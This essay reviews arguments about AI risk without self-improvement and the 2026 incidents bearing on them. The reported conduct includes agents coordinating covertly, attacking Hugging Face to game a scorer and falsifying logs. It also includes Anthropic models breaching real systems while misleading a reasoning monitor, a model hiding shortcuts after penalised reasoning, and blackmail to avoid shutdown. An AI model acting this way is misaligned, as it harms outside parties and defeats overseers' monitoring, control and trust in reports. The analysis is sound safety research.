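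But they do not think a race to cut corners is inevitable. Garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and airlines all had such races, and regulators ended them by making companies pay for the harm they caused. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was careful and did better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had a notoriously poor safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. They also argue that countries have little reason to race when accidents mostly harm the country that was careless, as with nuclear power, which had no arms race like the one over nuclear weapons.

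These examples show that regulation can work when people can see the harm and tell who caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor's own counterexample is social media, where the harm is hard to trace and regulators have been slow. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large gap because armed forces have strong reasons to deploy powerful AI before their rivals do.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, while the sceptics look at the most cautious ones. A hospital may spend years evaluating a tool that predicts sepsis while its doctors type questions into ChatGPT. The reply also mentions that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people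 went on using it.

### Losing control gradually

An error can become permanent without any sudden disaster. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano expected a catastrophe to have two parts, and doubted the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. In the slow part, AI makes people far better at getting what they can measure. A police force might bring down reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it. In the sudden part, training happens to favour systems that expand their own influence, and these eventually cause a breakdown.

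Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their work. These systems now serve people's interests, roughly, partly because people vote, buy, strike and protest, but also because the systems depend on people's work. A government funded by taxes on wages has to care whether its people are healthy, educated and willing to work. If AI does the work and the government taxes AI companies instead, it has much less reason to listen to its citizens. Strikes also become less effective, and people who no longer earn wages have less money to spend, so they have less influence over what companies make.

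Each loss makes the others worse. For example, companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising for more of it. Remedies can also backfire. If the state pays everyone an income out of AI profits, people stay fed but become dependent on a state that no longer needs them. They might remain rich but have little say over the future, or, in a worse outcome, AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they can no longer afford to live. All of this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its user asked and none improved itself.

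Kulveit and colleagues concede that the idea might sound implausible, since people could notice what was happening and stop it. Jedlička (2026) bases his critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, on this point, arguing that such scenarios include every feedback that makes matters worse but omit those that would slow the process down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, often before the expected event arrives. Just as depositors can ruin a healthy bank by believing it will fail, the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict.

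Jedlička is right that a decline over decades with no serious opposition would be historically unusual. But opposition would not guarantee safety, and he expects the conflict itself to be disruptive. Past movements also had leverage because others needed their members as workers, soldiers or taxpayers. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether people resist while they still have that leverage. A slow transition gives them more time to resist but also makes resistance easier to put off.

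On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described what happens if people wait too long to act. Once they have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done. The AI workers could also stop anyone who tried to reverse the change, and nearly everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, would oppose reversing it.

Alex Flint's *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021) tries to make do with fewer assumptions still. The argument does not depend on a fast or slow takeoff, on one AI or many, or even on AI having goals. It goes like this:

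1. Every powerful system that exists today, such as a court or a search engine, needs people as working parts. AI may soon make it possible to build powerful systems that do not.
2. People are good at improving things by trial and error, but they cannot do this with human minds. Without human parts, they could improve every part of a system.
3. People would therefore gain power quickly, over years or decades.
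4. Over the past ten thousand years, as people gained power, the risk that they would destroy themselves also rose. It will probably rise again.

Flint then asks whether anyone is managing the spread of AI. AI seems to be spreading exactly as fast as ordinary economic incentives would predict. It would be a strange coincidence if this were also the wisest speed, so humanity is probably not choosing the speed at all.

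The argument's weak point is the historical trend. Humanity has only one history, and much of the rise in risk comes from a few inventions, above all nuclear weapons. Greater power has also removed some dangers, as Flint accepts. The argument doesn't require a fast takeoff, but it does require power to grow over years or decades rather than centuries. It gives people a reason to pay attention and look for something useful to do, but it can't be used to estimate how large the risk is.

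### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Robin Hanson, expect existing institutions to cope with powerful AI. They have made the most detailed recent case for this view, and its three main parts concern power, adoption and resilience.

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that a more capable AI does not automatically have more of it. People today can alter the planet's climate, while prehistoric people could not, though their brains were nearly the same. The difference is knowledge and tools, and AI is one more tool. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they want to stop AI from turning capability into power. They think most AI safety researchers have given up on that and hope instead to make an all-powerful AI behave well.

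Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's methods for controlling AI come from ordinary engineering. Operators can give a system access only to what it needs, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI this way. Such control is much easier if AI never becomes far more capable than people who use AI themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that it won't at most real-world tasks. For example, they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

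The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at human level. The best performer in a city of a million usually beats the best in a village of a hundred, and new methods keep raising the record. The project accepts that controls of this kind can work on AI close to human level, and that they might work indefinitely if AI stayed there. It does not expect them to hold against something far more capable. Similarly, a good password protects an email account from ordinary criminals but not from a determined intelligence agency.

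This reply, however, brings back recursive self-improvement, which the four premises left out. The AI Futures Project says its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is that it expects AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. Without that loop, the better answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people may hand power to AI, so it may not have to seize it. Least privilege protects a bank only as long as the bank keeps to it, and competition gives the bank a reason to grant its AI a little more access each year.

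Slow adoption would limit how quickly that happens. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real use, which shows why institutions are careful. By August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

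The AI Futures Project answers with other surveys, in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Both sets of figures can be true, because many people may each use a tool for only a few minutes a day. For a gradual loss of control, hours of use and the importance of the decisions matter more than the number of users, so the sceptics have the better evidence on that scenario. For an intelligence explosion, AI use within AI companies matters most, and those companies adopt it very quickly. The post *AI is not normal technology* adds that slow early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

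Slow adoption does not protect against criminals either. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI was changing the labour market slowly, but thought the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons could justify extraordinary measures, such as banning the sale of dangerous models. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They agreed that attackers need not wait for organisations to adopt AI. They argued that the risk of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can absorb an attack.

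They prefer resilience to restrictions because freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so a ban would soon lose its effect. Their main precedent is the early internet, when a teenager could take down major websites. Society responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing fixes, rather than by restricting access to computers. Programs that find security flaws far faster than any unaided human have been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited greatly from them. A biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and each of these gives the authorities a chance to stop it.

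This is a strong case for resilience as a policy, but it gives less reason to expect resilience to happen. Kapoor and Narayanan write that many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, and that the US government's efforts have been underwhelming. Resilience also depends on recovering from attacks and learning from them, so it works much better against a series of survivable harms than against a danger that people have to handle correctly the first time.

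Narayanan and Kapoor also put catastrophic misalignment in a separate class of "speculative" risks, where the true risk might be zero and further research could show it. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact. The AI Futures Project replies that in early 2020, some people called a COVID pandemic too speculative to act on, and by the time they were certain, it was too late. The asteroid comparison works only if the measurements arrive well before the impact, and AI researchers cannot count on the seven years of warning that astronomers had.

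### What self-improvement would add

Self-improvement would make each of the four premises harder to dismiss. Toby Ord, who thinks it probably won't lead to an intelligence explosion, nevertheless sees four special dangers in it. All of them could follow from a merely temporary speed-up:

- AI may speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety. Developers would then reach any given level of capability less well prepared than they would otherwise have been.
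- A misaligned AI could pass its goals on. If GPT-8 were secretly working against its developers while it helped to design GPT-9, it could give its successor the same aims, and so corrupt a whole line of models.
- Society could lose its warning shots. People learned to regulate cars and guns from limited harms, but five years of AI progress in a single year might skip the stage at which failures are alarming and still manageable.
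- The leading company could get far ahead. Suppose a rival is one year behind when the leader's progress speeds up fivefold. A year later, the leader has gained five years' worth of progress and the rival only one, so the gap has grown from one year to five.

The fourth danger concentrates power further and gives companies a stronger reason to race, since a small lead at the right moment could become a decisive one. The others mostly leave less time for testing or make the tests less trustworthy. If a safety test takes three months, developers who release a new model once a year have nine months left to act on the result, while those who release one every month will have deployed two more before the test is over, unless they agree to wait.

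Mennen reached similar conclusions by considering an AI that tried to take over without an intelligence explosion. Such an AI would be only somewhat more capable than people, so it would be more likely to fail, and efforts to contain it would be more useful. Several AIs would probably reach that level at around the same time, leaving power less concentrated, and people would be more likely to see the danger coming. Mennen concluded that safety work done far in advance should focus on risks that involve an explosion, because the others are easier to deal with late. So even someone who thinks AI would be dangerous without self-improvement may have good reason to plan mainly for the case in which it happens.

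### Large accidents and extinction

The four premises are convincing for large accidents even without self-improvement. An accident needs only a capable system with broad access, a fault that testing missed and an operator in a hurry. The AI does not have to be hostile or outnumber people. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that regulation and good engineering can keep such accidents rare, but that is a reason to do the safety work. The fourth premise is not hard to satisfy either, because if a hospital system fails across a whole country, the deaths it causes are permanent even if society recovers.

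Extinction requires much more. Many AIs would have to fail in the same direction at once, or one would have to multiply unnoticed, and people would then have to lose everywhere. Copies of one model share the same flaws, which makes the first more plausible. But Karnofsky simply assumes that the AIs would be hostile and coordinated, and he considers civilisation robust because it survived two world wars without coming very close to collapse. We can learn little from history about how an attempt to kill everyone would go, because hardly anyone has seriously tried.

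The gradual route doesn't require hostile AI, but it does require people to keep giving up influence until they can no longer take it back. Kulveit and colleagues say this could plausibly end in extinction, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow social harms to be extremely serious but probably not existential. Permanent loss of control is more plausible than extinction on this route, because extinction would also require whatever replaces humans to leave them without the means to live.

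Someone who rejects the idea of recursive self-improvement therefore still has good reason to expect serious accidents, and some reason to fear a permanent loss of control. The argument that AI could cause extinction depends more on how capable AI becomes. If AI stays near human level, an attack would have to succeed through numbers, speed and coordination, and people would have a real chance of defeating it. If AI goes far beyond human level, through self-improvement or decades of ordinary research, that chance shrinks, and so does the protection that Narayanan and Kapoor expect from keeping AI under control.

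## How well is the behaviour of current AI systems understood?

The argument that AI could be dangerous without improving itself rests on the premise that nobody will be able to reliably predict or check how powerful systems behave. Current systems offer a partial test of this premise. It would look weak if developers could predict what their models will do in new situations, and could find and remove the cause whenever their predictions were wrong.

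Developers are likely to struggle to understand a language model's behaviour because nobody writes it line by line, as programmers do with ordinary software. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and developers can't simply look through them to find what the model has learned. Instead, they mostly rely on tests and on the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it acts.

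### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied what the agents did and why for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

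Hundreds of agents apparently attacked an outside company to get a passing score on a test. Many had been given tasks that were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended, so they looked for another way to pass. Within hours they could produce the right answers, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. The investigators think the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could get around this check, rather than to steal answer keys. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

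AI models had cheated on tests before, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident also organised themselves. While it was active, one agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group. Many joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task, but at least one refused because it judged the attack malicious. The attack surprised even Cotra, and Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls it a major warning shot and perhaps the last.

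The investigators could reconstruct much of this afterwards, mainly because the agents had written down their reasoning. But the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The records were not entirely trustworthy either, because agents had tried to alter the logs of their own actions and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

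The agents' goals also do not explain why OpenAI's training produced agents that would go this far to achieve them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes or earlier incidents during training, so it could not answer these questions.

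### Anthropic changes its explanation

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reported that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations. It published these cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it disclosed a fourth case, from January. All four happened during exercises in which a model has to break into a target computer and retrieve a secret. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected.

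In July, Anthropic described the incidents in which its models attacked real companies as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The models had repeatedly written in their chains of thought that the internet around them was a simulation, so the attacks seemed to be mistakes. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company also blamed the models' reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In its full assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

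Experiments had changed Anthropic's mind. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had spread harmful software to 15 outside systems and entered a security company's database. Researchers re-ran the model from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that had not been working on the task were much more likely to conclude from pieces of the original evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic's explanation is that Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it carry on, and was reckless about the consequences.

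The other models that Anthropic examined closely went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, so telling it this would not have helped. It assumed that it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target in the exercise, and it became much less likely to proceed when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was inside a complete replica. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake.

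In that last case the model stopped, but when the researchers re-ran it from parts of the same incident, it usually went on attacking. The incident could by chance have gone differently, and would then probably have been worse. AI models are generally hard to judge from what they have done so far, because a developer who sees a model stop once may have seen its usual behaviour or a lucky exception.

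Anthropic then looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its training data and in earlier models, going back to the Claude 4 series. It found examples in training, but these examples did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a definitive cause. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It now has such tests, but thinks other gaps probably remain.

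A sceptic could fairly reply that this was an engineering failure that ordinary precautions would have prevented. Anthropic agrees that nothing would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The models were also running without the safeguards that released versions have, and the company's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour when tested on the incidents. So developers do not always need to understand a model to contain it.

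However, some checks depend on that understanding. A monitor that read the models' chains of thought missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Setup errors don't explain every case either. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access for one of its tests, and in a small number of runs they took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and added tighter access controls and live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

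### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they train it on some and hope that what it learns will generalise, or carry over to the rest. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of training generalise best. They used fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes behaved badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

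Training on examples of good responses reduced blackmail much more when the examples included reasons. In one test reported in Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on the responses alone cut the blackmail rate only from 22% to 15%. When the same responses also worked through the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to 3%.

The examples helped even when they did not resemble the test. In another data set, people faced ethical dilemmas and the AI advised them, so the model was not trained on dilemmas of its own. Three million tokens of this material (a token is a word or part of one) worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that imitated the test. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, together with stories about AIs that behave well, also cut misbehaviour by more than a factor of three.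 Training on cases like those in the test raised the score on that test but did not improve the results of separate audits.

These results are encouraging because they suggest that a model can learn something more general than a list of approved answers. They also give a reason to distrust good scores when a developer has trained a model on something close to the test. But Kutasov and colleagues ran the experiments on older models and measured much of the improvement on fictional dilemmas. A model that refuses to blackmail an imaginary engineer might still behave badly in a hacking exercise as long as Anthropic's incidents, which each lasted at least ten hours.

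Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results from Kutasov and colleagues, which showed that some kinds of training carry over much better than others. Developers lack a way to tell beforehand which lessons will carry over and how far.

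The interpretability team used to work mainly on a long-term plan to fully understand how neural networks produce their behaviour. Over the past year it has shifted towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words. The team is now trying to meet urgent needs without the full understanding it had hoped for, though this does not mean that the original plan failed.

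Google found another way for training to go wrong. Models sometimes take shortcuts to a high score without doing the task properly, and developers penalise this when they catch it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one training run, Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the company's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the proportion of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

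If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and actual shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. Most of the apparent improvement would then have come from the model writing less about what it was doing.

In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The penalised run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. Still, investigators relied on written reasoning to work out why agents attacked Hugging Face, and a developer could damage that source of evidence by accident. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

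Written reasoning may become less useful even if nobody makes this mistake. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

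### Evidence that models are getting safer

Some newer models behave much better in tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to be sealed off). Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

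Anthropic had already seen some improvement in a simulated reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that newer training methods helped. It has some experimental support for this, because more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training.

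It is hard to know how much of this improvement would persist outside a test. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one alignment test. A model might behave better because it suspects that someone is watching, or worse because it thinks that nothing it does is real. In Anthropic's reconstruction, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Test results could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

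AI can also help to fix some faults. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, such as deception and privacy violations. It found an improvement for all ten without making the models less capable. This shows that developers can often reduce a fault once they have named it and can measure it. This approach helps less with a failure like Mythos 5's, for which nobody had written a test. A better benchmark score may also not carry over to behaviour outside the benchmark, as Kutasov and colleagues found when they trained on cases close to their test.

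Most people use AI for benign tasks, such as help with emails, homework and code, and the usual failure is a wrong answer. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The company also searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training, and found no other case as severe as the four it disclosed. Software first picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. Claude might accept the same bad arguments that Mythos 5 used to mislead the monitor, but the search did find all four known incidents again.

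Even before these improvements, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, judged most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), but remained very worried about future ones. The companies disclosed the break-ins eight months later. Hubinger's judgement can still be right about typical behaviour, because a model can be helpful in millions of conversations and do serious harm in a rare situation that nobody thought to test. Developers understand typical behaviour fairly well but know much less about these rare situations, which matter more as people give models longer tasks and wider access.

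### Did self-improvement cause these problems?

None of these failures required AI that runs its own research. People chose the training methods, designed the tests and decided how much access the models would have. At Google DeepMind, humans were still involved in most code changes in October. The causes investigators have found so far are ordinary, such as impossible tasks, a bad connection and a misplaced penalty.

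But the models of 2026 are an imperfect test of what happens without self-improvement, because AI already writes much of the leading companies' code and, by METR's estimate, had been speeding up Anthropic's progress since late 2025. The faster pace could have contributed to the failures, though no investigator has shown that it did.

The earlier blackmail cases are better evidence on this point. Models from several companies resorted to blackmail in fictional dilemmas in 2025, when Anthropic's best models belonged to the Claude 4 family and the acceleration that METR measured had not yet begun. Nobody was harmed, but the cases show that developers already could not reliably predict their models' behaviour while humans did nearly all of the research. Researchers can study that problem in existing models, whether or not an intelligence explosion follows.

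## Is early safety work justified only if takeoff is fast?

Robin Hanson accepts that AI will one day be a large part of the world and that its dangers will deserve a great deal of effort. But he has long argued that most of this effort should come later, unless one small project is likely to outgrow everyone else. If he is right, nobody can justify much safety work today without first forecasting takeoff.

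### Hanson's argument for waiting

Hanson's 2017 essay on his blog, Overcoming Bias, compares AI to organisations. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than any individual and, in his view, smarter too, yet none has destroyed the world. Outsiders keep them in check through law, competition, social norms and politics, not by approving their every action or studying their motives. People can sue a firm that harms them, stop dealing with it, shame it, or shut it out of political coalitions. The people who build an AI have good reason to keep it under control, because they lose their investment if they fail. Hanson saw little reason for anyone else to worry about controlling it, especially decades or centuries in advance.

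In Hanson's version of foom, a small team finds a big improvement to its AI's design, and the improved AI helps to find several more while other teams hardly improve. Within hours to months, the system is better than the rest of the world combined at stealing resources or at improving itself. No court or competitor could then restrain it, so safety would depend on the design it started with. Hanson stressed that someone could expect machines far smarter than people to arrive soon and speed up the whole economy, and still not expect foom. He concluded that if foom is unlikely, working on AI risk now may be much less valuable.

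In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson argued that waiting should be the default because people will know more later and will have more resources if they save now. He imagined asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. They could have done almost nothing useful, and founding a field to study the problem would have been absurd. Engineers do anticipate failures that have never happened, by asking what would follow if a particular pipe burst, but they need a detailed design of the plant to do it. Most problems also appear on a small scale first, as car crashes do.

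How much warning people get depends on what Hanson calls lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few big jumps instead of many small steps. Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it depends on one breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, there is a 0.5% chance of it next year, which Hanson thought high enough to act on. If it depends on thousands of small advances, their delays average out, and AI might arrive between 180 and 220 years from now, so the chance of it next year is practically zero. Hanson thought the second case much closer to the truth. For example, the most cited research papers account for a small share of all citations, and the best locomotives have improved mostly in small steps since about 1800.

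*Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Overcoming Bias, 2022) applies the argument for waiting to everyday cases. If an AI stopped sending taxis to passengers, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. An AI that ran a firm or an army might stop obeying its owners, but people already know how to deal with coups, and one firm's loss of control rarely threatens its neighbours. Where an accident could hurt bystanders, as with cars or planes, owners can carry liability insurance. Money invested now instead of spent would also pay for far more analysis later.

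This argument assumes both that foom is unlikely and that there is plenty of time. In 2019, Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. His interviewers described Paul Christiano's plan for making systems built with existing techniques safe. Hanson had no objection to the plan if those techniques would produce broad human-level AI within 20 years, but he thought that unlikely. So even by Hanson's reasoning, a short timeline could justify early work without foom.

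### Wei Dai's reasons for urgency without foom

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, drafted a reply in 2017 and posted it in 2019. He gave four reasons for urgency that do not require a single AI to take over the world:

- **Property rights may fail.** If AIs become much more capable than people, they may not respect what people own, even if many AIs advance together and none dominates.
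- **Alignment has a cost.** Giving an AI the right values, and keeping them from drifting, makes it more expensive to design and to run. If the first human-level AIs lack this, aligned ones may never catch up with them.
- **AIs may come to control most of the economy.** This might seem slow to the AIs but fast to people, who would have little time to solve the problem before human values governed only a small share of the future.
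- **Persuasion may outrun defence.** By the time human-level AIs make it obvious that alignment is hard, superintelligence may be close. It could change what people believe and want, and someone without an equally capable, aligned AI could not protect their own mind.

Hanson could accept several of these and still prefer to wait. He had objected that an earlier argument of Christiano's explained why the outcome might be bad but not why anyone had to act far ahead of time. The same objection applies to the argument about the failure of property rights. The worry about persuasion does give a reason to act early, but only if takeoff is fast, meaning that superintelligence follows human-level AI quickly. It doesn't depend on foom, because many companies could go through a fast takeoff together.

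The cost of alignment is a better reason to start early, because it applies even if takeoff is slow. If companies build an industry on cheap, badly aligned systems, a safer design that arrives ten years later has to compete with them. One commenter objected that developers already have to make AI controllable, since nobody can use a system that ignores its instructions. This is true of failures that customers notice, but developers have less reason to fix a model that does its work well and misbehaves only in rare situations.

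### Can later resources replace earlier work?

In the discussion under Wei Dai's post, Hanson argued that "solving problems is mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted." If so, a large effort after the first signs of trouble could make up for a late start.

Several people doubted this. One pointed out that science has not sped up a thousandfold when funders have given it a thousand times the resources. This may be because the easy discoveries have already been made, very talented people are scarce, or large groups coordinate badly. Newcomers also need more years of training as a field becomes more specialised. Another compared alignment to the discovery of general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that fifty Einsteins would not have finished fifty times as fast.

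A third commenter guessed that in software, output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that formula, a thousand programmers produce three times as much per year as ten. A project that takes ten people 30 years would take a thousand people ten years and use more than thirty times as much labour. The formula is only a guess, but it shows how a late start can be very expensive, even for someone with unlimited money.

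Some problems suit Hanson's view better. If a small team can make the crucial breakthrough, as happened with public-key encryption, many teams can try at once, each with its own chance of success. One commenter thought AI threats might be solved this way. AI can now also do some of the research. The study in which Claude reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour on public benchmarks suggests that later resources can replace earlier work wherever researchers can already measure success, but they are a worse substitute for earlier work to find out what to measure.

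Wei Dai then asked whether people can save talent the way they save money. A researcher who ignores alignment today does not cause two researchers to appear in ten years. A funder can save money, but will probably spend it when clear warning signs have already attracted plenty of other funding and qualified people are still scarce. Hanson replied that people must be able to move something, whether they call it resources or talent, or there would be nothing to debate. Wei Dai accepted that researchers could switch to another cause, but that differs from saving their effort for later. Hanson's reply shows that early work uses resources that could go elsewhere, but not that waiting would make more alignment researchers available when people need them.

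Wei Dai also thought the safest approaches might require solving philosophical problems that could take a century, in which case even a clear warning ten years ahead would come far too late. Hanson doubted that such philosophy would help much and expected more from work on the actual systems once they existed.

### What sign should end the waiting?

One participant asked what people should look for if there will be no foom. Another, speaking for Hanson's position, answered that people in the AI industry would have the time and skill to notice problems and start working on them. A third pointed out that some people at DeepMind and OpenAI had already done so, and asked whether that counted as the sign or whether everyone had to wait until an AI was visibly trying to take over.

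Christiano did not think foom very likely but still considered alignment urgent. When to start work depends on how hard the problems are, how much people's tools will improve, and how much time each possible warning would leave. Wei Dai thought the sign to start might already have passed. Hanson answered that AGI "isn't remotely close". He wanted a few people to track the problem and warn the rest, and distrusted calls for more than that because researchers in most fields want more money for their own field. Wei Dai replied that Christiano could earn more elsewhere and was spending his own money on other people's alignment research.

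When Hanson asked for a good argument that AGI was coming soon enough to justify a large effort, Wei Dai admitted that he knew of none. He quoted Christiano's guess that there was a 15% chance of human labour being obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them. He argued that automation had displaced jobs at a fairly steady pace for a century, and that only a huge jump could bring full AGI so soon. Wei Dai then asked how high the probability would have to be before substantial work became worthwhile. An argument for waiting needs such a threshold, because without one nobody can tell when to stop waiting.

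A later comment in the thread framed the disagreement more usefully, in terms of warning time, which is the interval between the first clear sign of a danger and the harm. Waiting can make sense even when events move fast, if people get enough warning and can move resources quickly. On this view, takeoff speed matters mainly because a faster takeoff usually leaves less warning time.

### Have the signs appeared?

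Christiano gave his forecast in 2018, so the ten years it covers end in 2028. Most people still work for a living, and Hanson may well win the bet. His winning would not by itself show that 15% was too high, since an event with a 15% chance usually doesn't happen. But the forecast no longer looks extreme. Even Ege Erdil, a relative sceptic, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within about three years at roughly 15%. Such an explosion would not make all human labour obsolete at once, but it would bring that point much closer.

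A measure of the whole economy can fail to warn of takeoff, because it can stay low while AI changes the few companies that matter most. In Overcoming Bias' *AI Boom Bet Offers*, Hanson reasoned that if software were about to take over many jobs, businesses would buy much more computer hardware to run it. Computer and electronics hardware made up 1.56% of the US economy in 2012, down from 2.3% in 1997. He offered 20 to 1 odds that the share would not rise above 5% by 2025, and nobody accepted. He would very probably have won, since all US manufacturing is only about a tenth of the economy. Yet if METR is right, AI was accelerating Anthropic's research by late 2025.

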